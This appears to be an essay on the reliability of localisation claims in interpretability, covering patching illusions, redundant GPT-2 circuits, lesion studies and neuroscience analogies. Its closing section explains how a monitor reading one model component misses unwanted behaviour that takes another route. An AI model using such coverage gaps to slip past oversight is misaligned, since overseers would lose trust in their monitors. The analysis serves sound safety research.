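Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher wants the network to behave as if it were 5. Copying the third unit's activity from a run with input 5 has this effect, but so does patching along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This patch changes the hidden activity from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes $2\times2+1=5$. The first unit's activity differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the dormant second unit. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the first two units carry the signal.

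Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small when they looked for the signal that determines which of the two names the name movers copy. Earlier work had found no significant role for the MLP in layer 8. Patching that MLP's whole activity strengthened the preference for the right name by 8 per cent, but patching along a single direction within it, chosen to have the largest effect, weakened the preference by 46.7 per cent. Most of this effect depended on a part of the direction that had no connection to the output. Without that part, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent.

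A direction in the residual stream passed the same check. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, enough to reverse it on average, and by 127.5 per cent after the researchers removed the part that the next layers could not read directly. A result is therefore suspect when patching one direction works much better than patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues think dormant routes explain why rank-one edits such as ROME can change a fact at a layer where the model doesn't store it.

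There are two reasonable objections. The first is that the distinction in the three-unit example depends partly on how one draws the axes, because after a suitable rotation the supposedly illusory direction becomes the one the network uses. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix the activity of separate components. The second objection, from Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, is that a direction that predicts and controls behaviour is useful whether or not the model normally relies on it. That is true for steering a model, but such a direction doesn't help someone who wants to know which part the model uses when nobody intervenes.

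### Too many edges and too many circuits

Nobody can test every combination of edges. The 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small form about 528 million pairs, and the number of possible sets of edges has almost ten thousand digits. Even cutting edges one at a time takes a lot of computation in larger models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests each edge directly only in GPT-2, because the larger models in the study have about a million edges and each test requires a separate run.

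Researchers can test all combinations in very small networks, and they often find many that work. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to decide whether exactly one of two inputs was on. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly on their own. They found 3,209 such circuits for another task, in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

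These counts probably exaggerate the number of distinct explanations, since adding a harmless unit to a working circuit produces another working circuit. The tests also ran each circuit with everything else removed, so some circuits may contribute little in the full network. But Méloux and colleagues also found multiple solutions when they matched the network's internal states to step-by-step algorithms, and harmless extra units explain that result less easily. Larger networks had more possible explanations, while networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Language models are large and do many tasks, so we can't predict from these results how ambiguous their circuits will be.

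Chen and colleagues looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small by penalising the reuse of edges from a circuit they had already found. For the sentence about Mary and John, they obtained two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each produced the right name every time with all other edges set to zero. The two circuits shared only 96 edges, roughly twice the 46 or so that two random sets of these sizes would share.

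When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between two names, although more than 90 per cent of the second circuit's edges were still there. This casts doubt on their conclusion that the model contains several independent mechanisms for the task, all active in normal use. If the second circuit were independent, the model should have kept working. The edges that the two circuits share may be crucial, or the damaged remainder of the model may interfere with the second circuit.

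Another of their experiments favours the shared edges. By comparing many circuits for the task, they found three edges that were enough to choose the right name in 86.7 per cent of cases with everything else set to zero. The edges form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. Chen and colleagues then cut these edges in the full model:

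| Edges cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one of the three | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

Testing edges one at a time would have missed all three edges. Setting them to zero apparently misdirected the rest of the model, so the result is not simple evidence that the edges are necessary for finding the name. A model that had only lost the information should be right about half the time, but this one ranked the wrong name higher in more than two thirds of cases.

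The head in this chain also seems to be one that Vaidyanathan and colleagues class as a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the right answer in the intact model. It could still produce the right answer in isolation. With only its value input left, the head can't select which positions to attend to, so it probably weighs them all about equally. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, "John" will lose more than "Mary" because it appears twice. The chain would then give the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

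Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges are dispensable, because they found good circuits without them after separating the sentences by the order of the names. But when the answer is always the first name mentioned, a circuit can score perfectly by outputting that name, regardless of who gave the drink to whom. Running each circuit on sentences with the other order would show whether it identifies the recipient or only outputs the name in a particular position.

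## Whether the lesson from dream research applies to neural networks

Applying the history of dream research to interpretability takes an argument with four premises:

1. Dream researchers credited one region with dreaming on evidence that showed only that the region was involved.
2. Later evidence showed that dreaming depends on several sites and on the routes between them.
3. Interpretability researchers use similar evidence when they credit one component with a behaviour.
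4. Neural networks share the features of the brain that made the inference fail.

If all four are true, we should distrust any claim that a single component produces a behaviour until someone has tested it against the alternatives.

### What went wrong in dream research

The first premise holds for the pons, which Hobson and McCarley credited with producing dreams because of the physiology of REM sleep. It doesn't hold for the occipital lobe, which became a "dream center" because of one woman's stroke, and damage is better evidence than activity. In both cases the evidence fitted several explanations, and people (mainly journalists, in the stroke case) chose the one that placed dreaming in one part of the brain.

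The correction makes the history more relevant to interpretability. The stroke case shows that interventions can mislead researchers in the same way as brain scans, so researchers who ablate a network's components could make the same mistake.

The second premise is partly right. Damage at several sites can stop dreaming, but there is little evidence about the connections between those sites, and a leading method for mapping networks is disputed.

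Dreaming is also a single case, and people cite it because it went badly. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, point out that neuroscientists have long known the location of the circuits that take part in processing speech, but lacked an account of what each part did. To decide how much to distrust localisations in general, we would have to count the ones that held up as well as the ones that failed.

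### Better experiments, similar mistakes

Interpretability researchers use activity evidence when they rely on probes or on labels for learned features, and ablation resembles a lesion. But they can also restore one component in a damaged run, cut a single edge, or hold the likely backups fixed, none of which is possible in a patient who has stopped dreaming. The third premise is therefore true of many published claims, but researchers can get stronger evidence.

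Even a good set of interventions can leave a component's role unclear. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one model, ablating five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer in clock-time arithmetic by 1.875, equivalent to cutting its probability to about 15 per cent of the original. The drop on other kinds of prompt was at most 0.486. A probe could decode information about the task from the selected heads, and restoring the leading head's activity while the model processed the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage.

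This head apparently carries broad information about the prompt, although many researchers would conclude that it tells the model which operation to perform. Quirke tested that conclusion by copying the head's activity from a prompt that asked for addition into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, as expected if the head carried an instruction to add. But it rose by 1.338 in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation. The case for an "addition" signal would have been strong if only the copy from the addition prompt had changed the answer.

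The full test covered only about eight of the 15 combinations of model and task. A head could also fail the test despite helping to select an operation in its own prompt, if the signal it produces doesn't work in another prompt. Still, evidence that the head was necessary, combined with a successful probe and a successful repair, did not establish what the head did.

The choice of control can also make a function appear localised. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a search for the components behind a model's explanations of its own answers. The top 24 components recovered 2.42 times as much of the effect as random ones. This doesn't establish a concentrated mechanism, because some components matter for almost any output and will beat random ones on almost any task. The paper warns that, when the signal is weak, a control that ignores this general importance can produce an apparent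 localisation by itself.

Brain imaging has had the same problem. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and found "active" brain regions using the standard analyses of the time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability methods can mislead in the same way, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

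### How brains and language models differ

The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, because the differences point in both directions:

| | Dreaming brain | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the damage | Arteries largely determine where a stroke falls | The experimenter picks the component |
| Repeating the test | The damage is permanent, and the brain adapts | The experimenter can undo the damage and rerun the same prompt |
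| Observing the behaviour | The sleeper reports it after waking | The output is visible |
| Recording activity | Indirect and noisy | Exact values for every unit |
| Checking another group's result | Every brain is different | Anyone with the model can study the same component |
| Routes between parts | Bundles of fibres, only partly mapped | Every component can reach every later one |
| Information in one part | One region may serve several functions | One neuron may carry part of many features |
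| Anatomy | Major regions lie in roughly the same place in everyone | Researchers disagree about the units, and a function can move between models |

*Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), an essay by a researcher who studies artificial networks, lists many reasons these networks are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record from the same neurons again, while neuroscientists lose access when a probe comes out or a volunteer leaves. Several laboratories can also study the same network and build on one another's work. In dream research, by contrast, two theses from one university gave different accounts of where the damage lay in what was probably the same woman. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that neuroscientists have to design their methods around noise and scarce data, problems that interpretability researchers don't have.

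These advantages remove several of the errors that made strokes misleading, but they help less when the function isn't a visible behaviour. An experimenter can see whether a model writes "Mary", but has to infer whether it "knows" a fact or is being truthful, much as sleep researchers have to infer whether someone dreamed.

Neurologists can expect the next patient's occipital lobe to be in the same place as the last one's. Models are harder to study because they lack a settled anatomy. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm behind a behaviour stayed much the same during training and across models of different sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A claim about a particular attention head may therefore be correct for one model but useless for its next version.

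Redundancy and shared parts are problems in both systems, so the fourth premise holds for them. They are reasons to distrust claims that a behaviour depends on one component alone, or that a component isn't involved because ablating it has little effect. But they don't cast doubt on a careful claim that ablating a particular head lowers a particular score on a given set of prompts. Researchers can establish such results in a model far more firmly than anyone has established anything about which parts of the brain are needed for dreaming.

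### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a machine whose workings engineers already understood completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and video games, and treated three games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. In a simulation of the whole chip, they damaged its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still started:

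| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors in the second row form circuits for simple operations such as adding two numbers, and any program can use them. If one game fails and the others start, the likely reason is that only that game needed a certain operation before its first picture appeared. Someone who knew nothing about computers might instead conclude that some of the transistors are "Donkey Kong transistors", a finding Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

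Activity was no better a guide to function. Some transistors switched at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen. The researchers knew from the chip's design that the five they presented had no direct role in setting that brightness. They thought the correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Two details of the lesion experiment limit what it shows. The researchers damaged each transistor by forcing it permanently on, so a game could fail because the transistor sent false signals rather than because it stopped doing its normal work. Ablations that insert a misleading value into a language model have the same problem. The researchers also counted a game as working if the system drew the first frame, so they did not test whether anyone could play it.

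When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had had the same idea years earlier, and others said he was attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He argued that brains have backup circuits, rewire themselves as they learn, and have no separate software. He added that brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip.

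These objections have less force against a comparison between brains and language models. Models often have backups. Their abilities are in their weights, not in a separate program like a game console's, and they acquire those weights through training, without anyone designing each circuit. Of the features these objections raise, models lack only rewiring, because their weights normally stay fixed during use. On the chip, breaking a single transistor stopped everything in nine cases out of 20, so lesions made parts look more special than they were. An ablation in a language model can cause the same error, but it can also make an important part look idle because a backup takes over.

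The choice of behaviour may matter more than any of these differences. Jonas and Kording thought their lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation, because a whole game uses too many operations at once. Interpretability researchers often choose narrow tasks, such as completing a sentence with one of two names or closing a quotation. This makes their lesions easier to interpret than the chip's, but the advantage disappears when the behaviour is as broad as "language" or "truthfulness".

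Unlike a chip, an ordinary language model has no known right answer against which to check an explanation. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) still proposes trying neuroscience methods on artificial networks, and judging them by whether further experiments confirm the explanations they produce. It acknowledges the objection that networks may be too distributed for any simple description, and replies that some description should at least be shorter than a list of every weight and activation. This is a much weaker claim than that each behaviour has a single component.

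### Checking language models against stroke patients

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* proposes to supply the missing standard from neurology. If doctors know which brain injuries cause which language errors, perhaps that knowledge can be used to check claims about a model's parts. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers used records of stroke patients with aphasia to predict damage in 24 regions of the left hemisphere from each patient's mix of errors, such as saying "goat" for "sheep" or giving no answer.
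2. They added random noise to the weights in one layer of a 13-billion-parameter model, gave it the patients' picture-naming and sentence-completion tests, and classified its errors in the same way. They repeated this for different layers and amounts of noise.
3. They put each damaged model's mix of errors into the formula from the first step, which gave a predicted brain lesion.
4. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most like the model's, and with the average lesions of random groups of five.

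On picture naming, the prediction matched the similar patients better than random ones for 67.1 per cent of 1,987 damaged versions of the model. On sentence completion, it did so for 68.3 per cent of 2,228. Chance would give about 50 per cent. The correlation was higher by an average of only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The abstract mentions 410 patients, but the analyses used 214 for naming and 184 for sentence completion. Two of the researchers have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

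The comparison tests little about the language model, because the model contributes only the mix of errors, and the match depends on the link between errors and lesions in people. Suppose someone made up a mix of errors at random, and most happened to be errors of meaning. The formula would predict the damage usually found in patients who make errors of meaning. The five most similar patients would also make such errors, so their lesions would tend to match the prediction. A control with invented error profiles would show how much of the 67 per cent remains without any model.

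The score is also calculated without regard to which layer the researchers damaged, so it cannot confirm that a function belongs to that layer. They suggest using the method to check claims such as "the middle layers encode meaning", by damaging those layers and seeing whether the predicted lesions fall in brain areas that process meaning. But the useful part of that test is counting the errors, which requires no brain data. In their own counts, errors of meaning peaked after damage to layers 8 to 20 of 40. Roll and colleagues, who studied smaller models and removed weights instead of adding noise, found that problems with meaning and grammar came disproportionately from damage to early layers. Stroke data cannot settle that disagreement, but testing both kinds of damage on the same model might.

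The paper acknowledges several of these limits, including that the separation between errors of meaning and errors of sound may come from the human data, and that a silent patient and a silent model may have failed for different reasons. It also proposes a better test, which would start with each patient's errors and look for the damage to the model that best reproduces them. If patients with problems of meaning consistently matched one set of layers and patients with problems of sound matched another, the location of the damage would finally matter. The model may make too few errors of sound for this test, since language models work with tokens and never assemble a word from its sounds.

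### Does neuroscience add anything to causal analysis?

Vilas and colleagues think interpretability researchers can save time by learning from the older field of brain research. They argue that many interpretability researchers, like many brain researchers before them, find a component that affects a behaviour but never work out what it does. They think this may explain why researchers couldn't tell where to edit a fact from knowing where a model carries it. Because nobody had set out the steps by which a model recalls a fact, they suggest, researchers may have misjudged what the middle layers contribute. They also warn against mapping every connection first in the hope that an explanation will emerge, because large projects to map the brain's wiring achieved less than promised.

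Hu and colleagues describe an experiment worth copying. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, an area in each half of its brain shows a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced the area on one side, the pattern there soon returned. When they silenced both sides, it did not return before the end of the wait. Each side can apparently keep the plan and restore it in the other. If the pattern had returned after both were silenced, that would have meant a third area was holding it.

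Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, reach similar warnings from the theory of causal inference. They sort claims into three levels, using the example of a model that refuses harmful requests:

- Association: activity in a layer predicts whether the model refuses. This does not show that the layer produces the refusal.
- Intervention: changing the activity changes how often the model refuses on the prompts tested. This does not show that the layer is *the* mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attempts to get round the refusal.
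- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse. This says little about other prompts without a fuller account of how the model works.

Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at the next. Some researchers describe ablating a circuit as showing an effect of that ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". They also stress that an experiment can separate only explanations that predict different results. For example, a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one look and weigh the same, so weighing cannot tell them apart, but a magnet can.

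This argument does not depend on the brain. A sceptic could use the work of Joshi and colleagues to say that the comparison is unnecessary, although they do not attack it themselves. For instance, the mouse experiment tests for parallel routes, and anyone who had considered that an effect can have two sufficient causes could have designed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with a fish in a scanner, but it proposes a statistical and causal remedy, which is to test each explanation against explicit alternatives and state how uncertain it is.

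The sceptic is right that a result about an attention head should not be rejected because a stroke once misled neurologists, or accepted because it resembles a finding about the brain. But causal theory does not identify which alternative explanations are worth testing, and brain research supplies some of them, such as diaschisis and damage to fibres of passage. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes a similar middle position. It grants "major disanalogies" between brains and models but argues that researchers intervene on both for the same reason, to link parts to abilities.

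### What a wrong localisation costs

Developers act on localisations when they edit a component to remove a behaviour or monitor it to detect one. Either can fail if the behaviour has another route. Suppose that a monitor reads one component and catches 95 per cent of the cases in which an unwanted behaviour passes through it. If every test prompt uses that route, the monitor will appear to catch 95 per cent of all cases. If 30 per cent of cases in real use take a different route that the monitor cannot see, it will catch only

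$$0.7\times0.95\approx 0.67$$

or about two thirds. An edit that blocks the same component would leave the behaviour in place for the other 30 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because they all use the route the developer already knows. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) makes the general point that a causal link found on one set of inputs may not hold on others, and so may not give anyone a reliable way to fix a model.

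Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of treating a needed component as dispensable. The stroke-lesion paper suggests shrinking models by removing layers whose damage causes few errors. But one layer can compensate for the loss of another, so developers would need to test all the planned removals together.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that detailed causal searches require too much computation to be practical in models with more than 100 billion parameters. Methods that look for a small set of components give results that are easier to interpret, but they may overlook parts of the mechanism that are inactive in ordinary runs and often matter after an edit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats localisation as a useful starting point, not a complete analysis. It adds that for probes and steering, "localisation" usually means finding the layer or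 token position where the method works best. A developer can use that layer or position without believing that the behaviour is located there, as long as the tests cover the conditions of real use.

A monitor can detect some behaviours that researchers haven't located inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examines models that defer to a supposed authority mentioned in the prompt. Seven activation-patching tests failed to find a compact site for this tendency, perhaps because it is distributed or because the tests were too limited. Yet a monitor could detect it from the final answer alone. Such a monitor works however the model produces the behaviour, but only if the behaviour shows in the output, and it doesn't identify a component for a developer to edit.
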